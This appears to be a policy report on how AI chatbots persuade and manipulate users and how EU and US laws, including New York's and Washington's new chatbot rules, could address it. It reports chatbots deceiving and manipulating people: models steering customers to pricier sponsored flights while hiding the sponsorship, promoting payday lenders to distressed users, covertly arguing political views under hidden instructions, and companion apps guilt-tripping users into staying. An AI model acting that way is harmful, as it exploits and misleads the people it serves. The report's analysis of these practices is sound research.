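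Another set of experiments, published in *Nature* in December 2025, had chatbots argue for election candidates in several countries. David Rand, one of the researchers, told Scientific American that the effects were substantially bigger than he would expect from traditional campaign advertisements. Here too, supplying facts was one of the best predictors of success. The commentary *AI chatbots can persuade voters* reports that chatbots arguing for right-leaning candidates made more inaccurate claims across countries and models. Participants knew the chatbot would try to persuade them, according to Nature Asia (2025), so the results may not carry over to a real campaign.

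Changing someone's opinion is also different from getting them to act. Hackenburg, Hewitt and colleagues (2026), in *Artificial intelligence can persuade people to take political actions*, gave 14,779 UK adults the chance to sign real petitions. A short persuasive conversation raised the share who signed by 12.8 percentage points in one study and 19.7 in another. The conversations that changed opinions most did not produce the most signatures, and the fact-heavy approach produced the fewest. Most of the extra signatures came from people who already supported the cause. Signing a petition takes little effort, but a regulator who measured only changes of opinion could miss this kind of influence.

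### Does tailoring make it worse?

There is less evidence for the common fear that a chatbot will use what it remembers about people to find their weak spots than there is for the effect of one-sided facts. In the 2025 experiments by Hackenburg and colleagues, giving the model information about a person's views and background added less than one point to its persuasive effect, whichever method they used.

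In *Tailored to you*, Akbulut, Breuch and colleagues (2026) at Google DeepMind had 992 people talk to a chatbot about relationships once a day for five days. Some chatbots remembered earlier sessions, some had a user profile based on a survey, and some had neither. How close people felt to the chatbot and how competent they thought it was depended more on repeated use than on personalisation. Personalisation did affect how people shared information and sought advice, so it cannot be assumed to be harmless, but nobody had instructed these chatbots to steer users towards anything.

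Tailoring may matter more in shopping than in politics. In the e-book experiment, fitting the pitch to the reader was the only form of promotion that significantly predicted a sponsored choice. A reader's taste in novels is relevant to which novel to buy, whereas a voter's age and education are a poor guide to which argument about taxes will persuade them.

### Small effects in ordinary use

Most of these experiments paid people to discuss a topic that researchers had chosen. In *Eight weeks of stealth AI persuasion has little effect on political views*, Velez, Nikolovski and Kalla (2026) tested what happens when people choose their own topics. They built a general assistant and gave 3,160 registered voters in three US states four weeks to get used to it. For the next eight weeks, one group's assistant had hidden instructions to argue against the user's view of universal basic income, a regular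 government payment to everyone, whenever the subject could come up naturally.

The covert campaign moved opinion by 0.034 standard deviations (a measure of how widely opinions normally vary), equivalent to about one percentage point in a yes-or-no vote. A single openly persuasive conversation, which the researchers held with another group at the end, moved opinion by 0.36 standard deviations, or 21 points.

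The main obstacle was a lack of opportunity. The assistant brought up basic income in only about 3.4% of the treated group's conversations, and 40% of that group never saw it mentioned. The covert remarks also had little effect when they did appear, and people who used the assistant in ways that gave it more openings did not change their views more. Comparing the covert remarks with the open conversation somewhat exaggerates the gap, because the open conversation's effect was measured immediately, while a covert remark might have been weeks old. But even among people who had given the assistant an opening in the previous 24 hours, the effect was less than a third of the open conversation's.

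Compared with people using the unmodified assistant, those using the modified one also rated it as slightly more biased and were slightly less willing to keep using it or recommend it. A company that tried this would risk losing customers for very little political gain, although a one-point shift could still decide a close election. Velez and colleagues deliberately kept the instructions restrained and did not train the model to be more persuasive.

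This result is reassuring about politics but much less so about shopping, because someone who asks a chatbot which book or flight to buy has already raised the subject. In a smaller experiment that supports this, the same team paid participants to discuss social media with an assistant that gave either a balanced or a more favorable account of it. The more favorable account moved opinion by 0.168 standard deviations, about five times as much as the eight-week campaign, and more than half of the effect remained three weeks later.

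People can also discount what a chatbot tells them if they distrust its motives. In *Perceived political bias in large language models reduces persuasive abilities* (DiGiuseppe and Robison, 2026), 2,144 Americans talked with ChatGPT, which tried to correct an economic misconception they held. A warning that ChatGPT was biased against their party reduced the change in their beliefs by 28%. People who saw the warning argued back more, but most of the persuasive effect remained. The warning also did some harm, because it made people more likely to keep a false belief. Learning only that a machine wrote a message seems to matter less. *Labeling messages as AI-generated does not reduce their persuasive effects* found no significant difference in persuasiveness between policy messages with and without an AI label.

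### Sponsors, instructions and training

A sponsor's payment, an operator's instructions and a developer's training can all produce the same slanted answer, but they call for different remedies. A payment normally involves a contract, so the law can ban it or require the company to disclose it. An inspector can demand to see the operator's system prompt, and the operator can quickly rewrite it. A slant that comes from training isn't written down, so an inspector has to test the model to find it, and the developer may have to retrain the model to remove it.

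Experiments on "sponsored" answers mostly measure the effect of instructions. In the two book experiments, no sponsor paid, and the researchers told the chatbot what to promote. *Ads in AI Chatbots?* (Wu, Liu and colleagues, 2026) helps to separate the effect of instructions from other causes. The researchers gave 23 models a system prompt that encouraged them to favour certain airlines but did not strictly require it. A simulated customer then asked for a flight, and the model could recommend a cheap one or a sponsored one that cost nearly twice as much.

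Eighteen of the 23 models recommended the expensive flight more than half the time. Grok 4.1 Fast did so in 83% of cases and Claude 4.5 Opus in 28%. Both had the same instructions, so the gap must come from how their developers built and trained them. The size of the airline's commission had no consistent effect, which suggests that capping commissions would do little to change the answers.

Wu and colleagues found no false statements about the flights, but concealment was common. When GPT-5.1 brought up a sponsored flight that the customer had not asked for, it did not disclose the sponsorship 89% of the time. Many models became fairer when the system prompt told them to serve only the customer, but GPT-5.1 and GPT-5 Mini often still recommended the sponsored flight more than 90% of the time. An inspector who read only that system prompt would have concluded that customers were safe. Companies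 have since released newer models, which may behave differently.

Users may be able to protect themselves simply by asking for a neutral comparison table. Maier, Sopa and colleagues (2026), in *Just Ask for a Table*, repeated the flight test on 12 models. The ten with openly available weights recommended the sponsored flight 46.9% of the time on average, but only 1.0% of the time when the user first asked for such a table. The table puts the alternatives side by side, as a search page does. But users have to think of asking for it, and the test included only two flights, so the models had little chance to leave out a good option.

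Maier and colleagues also told models to promote payday lenders, which offer short-term loans at very high interest, and then had a simulated user describe money troubles. The two OpenAI models they tested, GPT-3.5 Turbo and GPT-4o, promoted such a lender in all 200 trials. People in financial distress are unlikely to ask for a neutral table, so a ban on promoting certain products to them would protect them better than advice on writing prompts.

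The clearest evidence on training comes from the 2025 political experiments. Hackenburg and colleagues compared two versions of GPT-4o that they believed were the same size and differed only in the later stages of training. The newer version moved opinion 3.5 points further, and its share of accurate claims was 12.5 points lower. OpenAI may not have intended either change. A regulator who had approved the older version would have needed to test the newer one separately.

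Rules about payments and system prompts would not cover some slants. Werner and colleagues mention that a model may favour products that happen to be common in its training text, though they did not test this. Outsiders can also publish web pages designed for chatbots to find and repeat. Velez and colleagues think biased sources of this kind could have larger effects than the hidden instructions they tested.

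## Which existing laws reach manipulation, and where do they stop?

Consumer law has long dealt with financial losses, so it fits a chatbot that talks someone into a more expensive flight better than one that applies emotional pressure. Suppose an adult who has used a companion app for months types that she is going to bed. The app answers "Please don't leave, I need you!", one of the lines that De Freitas tested, and she feels guilty and stays for a while. No employee wrote the line, and she pays nothing extra. For any law that might apply, an authority must prove each of a set of conditions, called elements. This reply meets some elements of each law but probably not all.

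### The AI Act's ban on manipulation

The EU's AI Act, a regulation of 2024, bans a short list of practices outright in its Article 5. These bans have applied since February 2025. Under Article 5(1)(a), which concerns manipulation, an authority has to show four things:

1. The system uses subliminal techniques, or "purposefully manipulative or deceptive" ones.
2. The technique has the objective or the effect of materially distorting people's behaviour, by appreciably impairing their ability to make an informed decision.
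3. It leads someone to take a decision they would not otherwise have taken.
4. The result is significant harm to somebody, or a reasonable likelihood of it.

The plea is not subliminal, at least under the narrow definition quoted in *Manipulation and the AI Act* (Krook, 2025), which covers only stimuli that people cannot consciously perceive, such as one lasting less than 50 milliseconds. It could still be "purposefully manipulative", but an authority would have to establish a purpose behind it.

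Krook attributes the purpose to the company. Replika's app store page offered users "an actual emotional connection", so he infers that its designers directly intended users to form one. He argues that they may also have indirectly intended whatever they knew was likely to follow, such as long hours on the app. His example, from Jeremy Bentham, is a hunter who shoots at a deer knowing that he is likely to hit the king as well. Krook also reads the Act as treating foreseeable outcomes as intended, based on a recital (an explanatory passage that precedes a law's articles) in the European Parliament's draft of July 2023. The final recital still says that a provider need not intend the harm, but the article keeps the word "purposefully". A company that kept such replies after De Freitas published his audit would have trouble claiming that they were accidental.

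The user could see the plea and may well have recognised it as a guilt trip. There could still be a breach, because the final recital also covers techniques that people notice but cannot control or resist. On this point the Act is closer to Klenk, who thinks manipulation can be open, than to Susser and colleagues.

In De Freitas's experiment, such a plea kept people on the app about half a minute longer than a neutral goodbye did, which is unusually good evidence that it changes behaviour. It is less clear that the plea impaired her ability to make an *informed* decision, because she knew what time it was and that she was tired, and the app hid neither fact from her.

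The case most likely fails because an extra half-minute of chatting is not significant harm. DIGILAW Clinique, a law clinic at SciencesPo, and BEUC, the European consumer organisation, say that the significant-harm requirement often excludes psychological harm. They want the Act to recognise dependency and emotional manipulation even without physical harm. But the recital in the Act's final text already lists psychological health, physical health and financial interests, and the Commission's February 2025 guidelines on prohibited practices also include psychological harm. The guidelines do not bind courts, so an amendment would still remove some doubt, but it would help with the goodbye only if it also lowered the threshold for significant harm.

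Article 5(1)(b) of the EU AI Act bans systems that exploit a person's vulnerability due to age, disability, or a specific social or economic situation, if they distort behaviour and cause significant harm or are reasonably likely to. The ban applies even if the system uses no manipulative technique. A 14-year-old user would qualify by age, and an adult with severe depression might qualify under disability. An adult who is merely lonely fits none of the three categories comfortably, although loneliness accounts for much of the effect of a chatbot's emotional plea.

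### Harm that builds up over months

Krook mainly objects that the Act will miss harm that builds up over many conversations, each of which seems insignificant. A chatbot could reinforce someone's despair for weeks or months without ever producing a message that looks dangerous by itself. He tests the Act on the case of a Belgian man who killed himself after six weeks of conversations with a chatbot called Eliza. The man's widow said he would still be alive without those conversations.

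Krook accepts that the Act covers "harms that may be accumulated over time", since the recital uses those words, but he has doubts about proof. The man was already in despair, so it would be difficult to attribute his death to the chatbot alone. The company wanted an engaging, friendly product and gained nothing from losing a user. Nobody brought a criminal or civil case, which Krook thinks may point to a lack of evidence on causation or intent.

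The Act's final wording answers part of this. A practice is unlawful if significant harm is "reasonably likely", so an authority would not have to prove that a chatbot caused a particular death. It could argue that a product that encourages despairing users month after month will probably harm some of them seriously. It also would not have to prove that the company meant to distort anyone's behaviour, because having that effect is enough. The recital's final text mentions accumulated harm where it discusses exploiting vulnerabilities, so a company might argue that the phrase applies only to Article 5(1)(b). That argument would be weak, because nothing in Article 5(1)(a) requires the harm to occur all at once.

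Even so, Krook is probably right about what will happen in practice. An authority would need evidence that months of use make serious harm likely, and little exists. The 28-day ChatGPT experiment could not show that heavy use caused loneliness or dependence, and the companies hold the best data on longer periods. An authority would also have a stronger case if it relied on a product's whole pattern of behaviour rather than a single goodbye message, but it would need many complete conversations to show that pattern.

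A law can avoid the difficulty of proving harm by requiring precautions in advance. The AI Act does this for systems it classes as high-risk, but Krook notes that chatbots are not in that class, and the think tank CFG says the same of the vast majority of consumer AI systems. Krook expects chatbot providers to have mainly transparency duties, including telling users that they are talking to a machine. News Decoder's *How hard can it be to break up with a bot?* reports that the EU now requires this notice. The Act's rules on emotion recognition usually don't apply to a chatbot that infers sadness from typed words because, as Krook points out, they cover only biometric data.

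Reclassifying therapeutic chatbots as high-risk would make their providers manage foreseeable risks in advance, including those that develop slowly. But a company could avoid the "therapeutic" category by never mentioning therapy. Replika's app store page, for example, offered a friend. People also take their troubles to general-purpose chatbots. SciencesPo's DIGILAW Clinique and BEUC instead propose stricter requirements for more immersive companions. That comes closer to the source of the risk, but "immersive" would need a definition. They also propose EU-wide liability rules that compensate psychological damage and ease the burden of proof, which would help victims prove causation after harm has occurred.

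Reclassification might not take effect quickly. Under the 2024 text, most high-risk obligations were due to apply from August 2026, but in November 2025 the Commission proposed postponing them. That proposal did not suspend the ban on manipulation, which was already in force.

### EU consumer law

The Unfair Commercial Practices Directive of 2005 (UCPD) covers how businesses treat consumers before, during and after a sale. Unlike the AI Act, it doesn't require significant harm, so it is a more promising basis for a case about the goodbye.

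The Directive bans aggressive practices, including undue influence, which means exploiting a position of power to pressure a consumer in a way that significantly limits their ability to make an informed decision. Lawyers usually apply this idea to a creditor or a salesman in someone's living room. An authority could argue that a company also has power over a user when its chatbot has become her closest confidant. The app's memory of her earlier chats would support the argument, especially if the plea used something she had confided.

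The practice must also affect a "transactional decision", a term that suggests buying, paying or cancelling, whereas our user only stayed up. Some interpretations of the Directive already include a decision to keep using a service, but a company can dispute them because the Directive does not say this explicitly.

Authorities normally judge a practice by its effect on the average consumer. If it targets an especially vulnerable group, they can judge it from that group's point of view, but the Directive defines vulnerability through mental or physical infirmity, age or credulity. Someone who has talked to a chatbot every night for months might find its displays of need harder to ignore than the average consumer would.

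An authority could probably overcome each of these obstacles, but it would have to overcome all of them in every case. *Digital Regulation*, an overview by the law firm Osborne Clarke, explains that addictive features can be found unfair under the Directive, but only after a case-by-case assessment. In *The EU Promises Digital Fairness*, Domínguez de Olazábal (2026) complains that deceptive design has spread even though existing law often already prohibits it. She is a policy adviser at European Digital Rights, a campaign group that has pushed for stricter rules.

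### The Digital Services Act and data protection law

Article 25 of the Digital Services Act (DSA), the EU's main law on online intermediaries, forbids interfaces that deceive or manipulate users or otherwise seriously impair their ability to make free and informed decisions. But it applies only to online platforms, services that store information for users and disseminate it to the public. A private conversation with a chatbot doesn't fit that definition well.

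Some companion apps may partly count as platforms because they let users publish characters for other people to talk to. Publishing a character looks like disseminating information to the public, but that does not mean every private chat with the character is covered. Article 25 of the DSA also does not apply to practices covered by the UCPD or the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR). Successfully arguing that the goodbye breaks consumer law could therefore take it outside Article 25.

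The GDPR governs what companies do with personal data, and a companion app collects very intimate data. If the app had used the woman's earlier remarks about loneliness to time or word its plea, an authority could ask what legal basis the company had for using them that way. SciencesPo's DIGILAW Clinique and BEUC doubt that consent is an adequate basis when users are vulnerable and disclose sensitive things in what seems like a private relationship. But a data protection authority has much weaker grounds to challenge a stock plea that uses no personal details.

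The best-known European penalty against a companion app came under this law. In May 2025 Italy's data protection authority, the Garante, fined Luka, the company behind Replika, €5 million. SciencesPo's DIGILAW Clinique and BEUC give three grounds: Luka had not identified a legal basis for processing users' data, its privacy policy was insufficient, and it did not check users' ages properly. None of these grounds concerns emotional manipulation, so a company could fix all three without changing how its chatbot responds when users say goodbye.

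The fine still matters for manipulation, because a proper age check keeps some children from being exposed to it. SciencesPo's DIGILAW Clinique and BEUC tested Replika and found strong guardrails, but also an immersive environment that fosters dependency. Restricting what a chatbot may discuss evidently does not stop it from keeping users through dependency.

### Unfairness and deception in the United States

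The main American provision is Section 5 of the Federal Trade Commission Act, which prohibits "unfair or deceptive acts or practices". Unfairness and deception are separate tests, and the Federal Trade Commission (FTC) needs to satisfy only one. Neither requires proof that the company meant to do wrong, so who wrote the plea matters less than under the AI Act.

A practice is unfair if it causes or is likely to cause substantial injury to consumers, they cannot reasonably avoid the injury, and benefits to consumers or competition do not outweigh it. An app that pleads with users when they say goodbye may not meet the first condition, because the FTC said in its 1980 policy statement that emotional impact will not ordinarily make a practice unfair. The FTC also accepted that a small harm to a very large number of people can be substantial, so the condition might be met if millions of users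 lost sleep. The FTC would have an easier case if the app pleaded with people who were trying to cancel a subscription, because each extra month costs them money.

The second condition is also difficult to meet, since the user could have closed the app. Most participants in De Freitas's experiment soon left, but they had little experience with their chatbot. The FTC could argue that someone who depends on a companion cannot leave so easily, but it would need evidence about established users.

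The third condition is the easiest to meet. The benefit has to come from the practice at issue. A company might argue, perhaps rightly, that its companion relieves loneliness, but the example of Flourish suggests that users can have a chatbot's company without being made to feel guilty.

To be deceptive, a statement, omission or practice must be likely to mislead consumers acting reasonably about something material, meaning something likely to affect what they do about a product. A chatbot's "I need you" is literally false, but the company would answer that a reasonable adult knows a program has no needs and that the user was enjoying a story. Guilt can also influence people who hold no false belief, as it did the woman who felt bad about pressing "regenerate". Replika's advertisement for "a companion that truly cares" is easier to challenge as deceptive because it makes a claim about the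 product to people deciding whether to get it.

The fear-of-missing-out hook, the most effective tactic in De Freitas's experiment, fits neither test well. It is not deceptive if the chatbot does have one more thing to say, and the user's curiosity is hard to call an injury.

Most states have consumer statutes modelled on Section 5. All of them address deception in some form, but not all prohibit unfairness as broadly as Section 5 does. Some also ban "unconscionable" conduct, which may better describe the exploitation of a dependent person. Many let consumers sue, which Section 5 does not. Utah's consumer protection agency has already taken action against Snap over a chatbot. *AI Companions Face FTC Complaint and New EU Rules* (Mills, 2026) lists a 67-page FTC complaint among the recent actions against companion platforms. A complaint contains allegations, so it does not settle whether emotional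 pressure alone is deceptive or unfair.

### What the Digital Fairness Act would change

On 11 November 2026 the European Commission proposed a Digital Fairness Act, which would repeal the Unfair Commercial Practices Directive (UCPD) and move much of its content into a regulation that applies directly in every member state. The EU Internet Law & Policy Blog's *The Digital Fairness Act* (2026) counts nearly twenty new obligations in the chapter on digital fairness, several of which are relevant to how a chatbot responds when a user says goodbye.

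| Provision | What it would do | Effect on the guilt-laden goodbye |
|---|---|---|
| Article 3(3) | Treat continuing to use a service as a transactional decision | The company could no longer argue that staying up to chat was not a commercial decision |
| Article 5(3) | Recognise vulnerability that comes from grave personal circumstances | Loneliness might count, if it is serious enough to impair judgement |
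| Article 10(1) | Ban interfaces that are likely to deceive or manipulate consumers | Probably covers the plea, if the chatbot's words count as part of the interface |
| Blacklist in Annex I | Ban ten deceptive patterns in all circumstances | Could cover a string of pleas, since one pattern is repeated attempts to reverse a decision |
| Article 17 | Require an off switch for certain features that encourage compulsive or excessive use | The user could turn a covered feature off, but it could be on when she installed the app |

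Article 10 would make the biggest difference. It resembles the DSA's rule but would apply to every trader with an online interface, including chatbot companies that are not platforms. It would cover interfaces that are *likely* to manipulate, without requiring significant harm. It is unclear whether an "interface" includes the sentences a language model generates during a conversation. The ban covers how a trader "operates" an interface as well as how it designs one, which favours a broad reading, but Parliament and the Council could settle this by mentioning generated conversation in the text.

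The blacklist was written with websites in mind. Punto Informatico's *Digital Fairness Act* summarised a leaked draft whose ten patterns included hidden renewal terms, confusing double negatives, constant pressure to change a choice already made, and notifications that falsely suggest somebody has contacted the user. The last of these could cover a companion app that sends "I've been thinking about you" to a user who has been away, but only if a regulator accepts that a chatbot's character counts as "somebody". The Commission could add patterns without new legislation, so it could later ban emotional appeals against leaving.

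Lawyers and campaigners read the new vulnerability test differently. In *Assessing the EU Digital Fairness Act and Its Promise of Consumer Protection*, Sibony, Esposito and colleagues (2026) welcome the recognition that personal circumstances, as well as age or disability, can make someone vulnerable. Domínguez de Olazábal points out that ordinary exhaustion, distress or loneliness can change how a person responds to pressure. These may not qualify under the proposal, which requires a misfortune or circumstance "of such gravity as to impair the consumer's judgment".

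She objects most strongly to Article 17. The Commission considered requiring companies to switch attention-maximising features off by default, but rejected this partly because it might disrupt business models and the consumer experience. In its consultation, 58% of the respondents who supported EU action on addictive design wanted consumers to opt in to such features, though respondents chose to take part and are not a representative sample of the public. Her more serious worry is that a company might use an off switch as a legal defence for a manipulative feature, and she wants the text to rule this out.

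The Information Technology and Innovation Foundation (ITIF, 2026), a think tank, raises the opposite objection. It calls "addictive design" a made-up category, says the Commission could cite no clinical evidence that the listed features cause addiction, and asks whether books and television would count too. The objection has some force against Article 17, under which a regulator would have to say how much use is "excessive", but much less against a rule on how chatbots respond to goodbyes. A user who says she is leaving has set her own limit, and nobody needs a diagnosis of addiction to see that a plea to stay is meant to change her mind.

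A second proposal, the KIDS Act, deals with children. The Commission presented it on 17 September 2026. It would require companion chatbots and general conversational chatbots that minors can access to avoid simulating relationships in ways "likely to create emotional dependencies". *Europe Wants to Regulate AI Friends. But How Do You Curb Dependency?* (Roeingh, 2026) explains that this addresses harm that emerges only over many innocuous exchanges. A companion chatbot might remember that a child was lonely yesterday, say it missed her and promise always to be there, though no single message would look harmful. Providers would have to assess the risks before release and, except for the smallest firms, keep monitoring afterwards.

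This would deal with much of the problem of proof that Krook raises, but only for minors. Roeingh also sees weaknesses in the proposal because it does not say where attachment becomes dependency and does not expressly address model training, which may be what makes a chatbot so agreeable and attentive.

Fernandes and Palumbo (2026) note in *From Buzzword to Legal Category* that these two proposals are the first EU legislative texts to use "addictive design" in their operative provisions. Neither is law yet. Parliament and the Council had not taken positions on the Digital Fairness Act when the Commission published it, and both can rewrite it. Its rules would apply 12 months after it enters into force, and the Commission could fine companies up to 6% of worldwide turnover for infringements that are widespread across the EU. Until then, an authority that wants to act on the goodbye will probably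 have to rely on the 2005 Directive.

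## Should particular emotional behaviours be banned?

Under the AI Act or consumer law, an authority that wants to act against a chatbot for making users feel guilty about leaving has to prove some consequence, such as significant harm or an effect on a transaction. A legislature can remove that burden by banning the behaviour itself, so that the authority only has to show that the chatbot did it. American states have gone furthest with this approach, mainly to protect minors, and New York has passed the broadest list of banned behaviours so far.

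### What New York's law covers

Governor Kathy Hochul signed S9051B, the New York State Senate's *Prohibition on Unsafe AI Companion Features for Minors* (2026), on 28 October 2026. It applies to any "covered AI companion", which means any generative AI system that people address in ordinary language and that gives "ongoing, adaptive responses". The system does not have to simulate a relationship, so the definition appears to include ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini. No court or regulator seems to have ruled on this yet, according to Bot Mutiny's *New York Bans Unsafe AI Chatbot Features for Minors* (2026).

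The bill's history supports the broad reading. An earlier version used the same definition for the term "advanced chatbot". Common Sense Media, a children's advocacy group that helped develop the bill, explained in a fact sheet, *Prohibition on Unsafe Chatbot Features for Minors*, that even more young people use general-purpose chatbots than companion chatbots, and that both can do the same kinds of harm. The legislature later changed the term but kept the definition.

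The law lists twelve "unsafe AI companion features".

| Clause | What the chatbot may not do | Limit within the clause |
|---|---|---|
| (a) | Suggest that it is a human character, is alive or feels human emotions | None |
| (b) | State or imply a personal or professional relationship with the user, or a position of authority | None |
| (c) | Offer personal opinions or make emotional appeals | None, and it applies even if the user asks |
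| (d) | Flatter the user or be sycophantic | None |
| (e) | Bring up the user's emotions | Direct responses to a prompt are allowed |
| (f) | Use information about the user's health, well-being or personal matters | Only if the information is over 12 hours old or from an earlier session |
| (g) | Deceive minors about being a machine without feelings | None |
| (h) | Simulate companionship or deceive minors in some other way | Only features that the attorney general names in regulations |
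| (i) | Promote or facilitate suicide, self-harm, disordered eating, or drug or alcohol abuse | None |
| (j) | Encourage secrecy about the chats, isolation, or avoiding help from professionals or appropriate adults | None |
| (k) | Optimise engagement | Only if this overrides the chatbot's safety guardrails |
| (l) | Produce, describe or facilitate sexually explicit conduct or child sexual abuse material | None |

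Clauses (i) and (l) mostly restrict topics. Most of the others are design rules, which govern how a product behaves or is built, whatever the topic. Some are broader than they first appear. Clause (a) covers both fictional and real characters, so a student might not be able to have the chatbot play Abraham Lincoln for a history lesson. *'As New York's mom Governor, I'm taking action'* (Gioino, 2026) describes clause (d) as a ban on flattery "built to keep kids engaged", but the statute doesn't limit the ban to flattery with that purpose. Clause (k) is weaker than it looks because it protects only the company's own guardrails, so it does little to restrict a company that has few.

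The law exempts a chatbot for customer service, or for "efficiency improvements or research or technical assistance", only if it cannot respond on any other topic. It also exempts tools for a business's internal use, but it has no exemption for education. An app that could answer only algebra questions might count as technical assistance, but a general assistant that helps with homework would not.

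The text gives 1 January 2027 as the effective date. Bot Mutiny cites one news report that gave 1 June 2027, and warns that the governor's approval memo may change the date. New York governors often use these memos to record amendments agreed with the legislature, so the details could still change.

### Why the restricted version becomes the default

A New York company may provide the listed features only if it does not know that the user is a minor and has used an approved method to establish that the user is an adult. An adult who has not gone through an age check therefore gets the same restricted chatbot as a child.

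Until the attorney general's rules take effect, a company may accept a user's own statement of their age, such as a typed date of birth, only if the user says they are a minor. The company must offer more than one method of age assurance, including at least one that avoids government identification or keeps the user anonymous to the company. It must normally delete the information immediately afterwards.

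The Business Council, a New York business lobby, argues in its memo *S.9051 (Gonzalez) / A.10379A (Bores)* that the bill contradicts itself, because it defines a covered minor by the company's "actual knowledge" but also makes the company check everyone's age. Bloomberg Law's *AI Chatbots For Minors To Face New Restrictions in NY Bill* dates the memo to 9 May. The two provisions can work together, however. If a 15-year-old gets through a proper age check, the company does not actually know that she is a minor and has probably not broken the law. A company that never checked her age cannot use its ignorance as a defence.

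The Council is right that, in practice, adults must prove their age to use features they now take for granted. A company could avoid age checks by giving everyone the restricted version. Whether many adults would mind depends on how much ordinary conversation the twelve clauses rule out.

### Four replies to a 15-year-old

Suppose a 15-year-old in New York uses a general-purpose chatbot for her schoolwork, and it gives her these replies on different days.

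| Reply | Clauses it may breach | How clear the breach is |
|---|---|---|
| "Excellent work", about a good essay | (d), and (c) if it begins "I think" | Doubtful under (d) if the praise is accurate |
| "I'll miss you" | (a), (b) and (c) | Clear |
| "You were nervous about your exam yesterday. How do you feel now?" | (e) and (f) | Clear, if she had not raised the subject today |
| "I found the novel's ending disappointing" | (c), and perhaps (a) | Clear, even if she asked |

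Praise is difficult to classify. Flattery usually means excessive or insincere praise, so telling a student that good work is good should not count. But the law does not define flattery or sycophancy, and a company unsure how well its chatbot judges essays may prefer that it never praise them. Praise can also be a problem when it is worded as a personal opinion, as in the Business Council's example of an AI tutor that says "I think you did a great job on that answer". The tutor could avoid this by saying "The answer is correct and the working is clear", with very little loss to the student.

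A chatbot that says "I'll miss you" suggests that it has feelings, implies a relationship with the user and may be appealing to the user's emotions. A student who wants help with her homework does not need the chatbot to say this.

A thoughtful teacher might ask the question about the exam. Under clause (f), the chatbot could respond to what the student tells it today but could not use what she said yesterday. This could be dangerous if she said yesterday that she was thinking of hurting herself. The clause contains no exception for safety, so it would appear to stop the chatbot from taking that into account today. The attorney general can make rules to carry out the law, but it is unclear whether those rules could add such an exception.

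The rule on opinions changes how the chatbot words an answer more than what it tells the user. The chatbot could still say "Many readers find the ending rushed" or "The ending is weak". The second probably complies because it isn't framed as a personal opinion, but it presents a matter of taste as a fact. "I found it disappointing" may be more honest wording for a teenager learning to judge books for herself, even though the chatbot had no such reaction.

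Of the four replies, only "I'll miss you" resembles the pressure that researchers have found in companion apps.

### The objections and the sponsors' case

The Business Council wrote its memo about an earlier version of the bill. Two of its main targets, a ban on first-person pronouns and a right for users to sue for punitive damages, are not in the law that Hochul signed. Some of its remaining examples are weak, such as its fear that the rule on emotional questions would cover "How can I help you today?", which does not ask about emotions. Its objections to the memory limit and the missing exemption for education are stronger, as the exam example shows. The Council adds that students who cannot afford a private tutor would lose most if companies withdrew educational tools.

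The Council also claims that the bill would "effectively ban minors" from important technology. The law bans features, and a chatbot can explain photosynthesis without expressing an opinion or a feeling. But a company has to suppress these behaviours reliably, and training can make sycophancy hard to remove. A company that could not do this might find it cheaper to shut minors out than to risk penalties.

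Justine Gluck of the Future of Privacy Forum, a nonprofit that studies data protection and AI governance, is more concerned about vagueness. She told the Associated Press, in Levy's *New York enacts ban on 'unsafe' chatbot behavior with kids* (2026), that several categories are broadly worded or undefined, which leaves open "where ordinary conversational responsiveness ends and prohibited behavior begins". Vague wording is a particular problem in this law because it covers so many chatbots. The maker of a homework assistant, unlike a companion company, has not chosen a risky business, but it must still work out what counts as a "personal relationship".

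State Senator Kristen Gonzalez developed the bill with Attorney General Letitia James and Common Sense Media, according to the New York State Senate's *State Senator Kristen Gonzalez Introduces Bill to Protect Minors from AI Chatbots*. The best argument for such a long list, given in the fact sheet, is that children who start with schoolwork and later turn to personal topics are more likely to treat a chatbot's replies as advice from a trusted friend. If so, praise and questions about exam nerves are part of the problem because they make the chatbot seem like a friend before the child raises anything serious, and a ban limited to romance or pleading would come too late.

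*New law signed by Hochul bans AI chatbots pretending to be human* (Yanes, 2026) cites a study by the research organisation RAND in which 19.2% of people aged 12 to 21 had used a chatbot for advice or help when they felt sad, angry, nervous or stressed. At the signing, Hochul shared a letter from a California mother whose 16-year-old son had died by suicide after long use of a chatbot. She said the chatbot had been "actively encouraging him" (LaCasse, *New York's governor signs youth AI chatbot safety bill*). This evidence supports clauses (i) and (j), but it does not show that a chatbot harms a child by giving its opinion of a novel.

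The sponsors have better support for covering general-purpose chatbots. The Virginia Division of Legislative Services' *2026 AI Chatbots Report* (2026) concludes that policymakers gain nothing meaningful by distinguishing "AI companions" from chatbots that people happen to use for companionship. It also finds that scientific evidence on minors is limited, so the idea that friendly homework help leads to harmful attachment is plausible but untested.

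The Business Council would have preferred to wait to see how New York's first companion law worked, since it took effect only in November 2025. But legislators would have learned little about bans by waiting, because that law covers notices and crisis protocols and does not cover flattery or guilt trips.

### Washington's "reasonable measures"

Washington's HB 2225, the State Legislature's *An Act Relating to regulation of artificial intelligence companion chatbots* (2026), became law in March 2026 and takes effect on 1 January 2027. It covers chatbots that give humanlike responses and can sustain a relationship across conversations. ChatGPT with its memory switched on might fit that description, but Hunton's *Washington State Enacts Law Regulating AI Companion Chatbots*, a law firm's summary, lists "general virtual assistants" and narrow educational tools among the exclusions.

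A company must take reasonable measures against "manipulative engagement techniques" that cause the chatbot to start or prolong an emotional relationship with a minor. The law gives eight examples:

- prompting the user to come back for emotional support or company;
- excessive praise meant to create attachment or prolong use;
- playing the part of a boyfriend or girlfriend;
- pretending to feel lonely, distressed, guilty or abandoned if the user tries to leave, spend less time on the app or close their account;
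- promoting isolation from family and friends, or total reliance on the chatbot;
- encouraging minors to keep things from parents or other trusted adults;
- discouraging breaks, or suggesting that the minor needs to return often;
- asking for gifts or purchases to keep the relationship going.

This list matches the research on companion apps much more closely than New York's does. Accurate praise and an opinion on a novel would be lawful. So would the question about the exam, unless the company sent it as a notification to draw the student back for emotional support. "I'll miss you" would be a problem if the chatbot said it in reply to a goodbye.

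An earlier version of Washington's bill told companies to prohibit these techniques. Legislators then added the words "reasonable measures", which matter a great deal because chatbots generate sentences by probability. Suppose a company has trained and filtered its chatbot carefully, but the chatbot still makes a plea in one of every 100,000 goodbyes from minors. A million goodbyes would then produce about ten pleas. In Washington, the state would have to show that the company's precautions were inadequate, and such a low rate might well suggest that they were adequate. In New York, each plea could be a violation. The company's best defence there would be that the law bans "design features", and that a rare accident is not one. But the law also applies "at any point" in an interaction, which suggests that a single reply can be enough.

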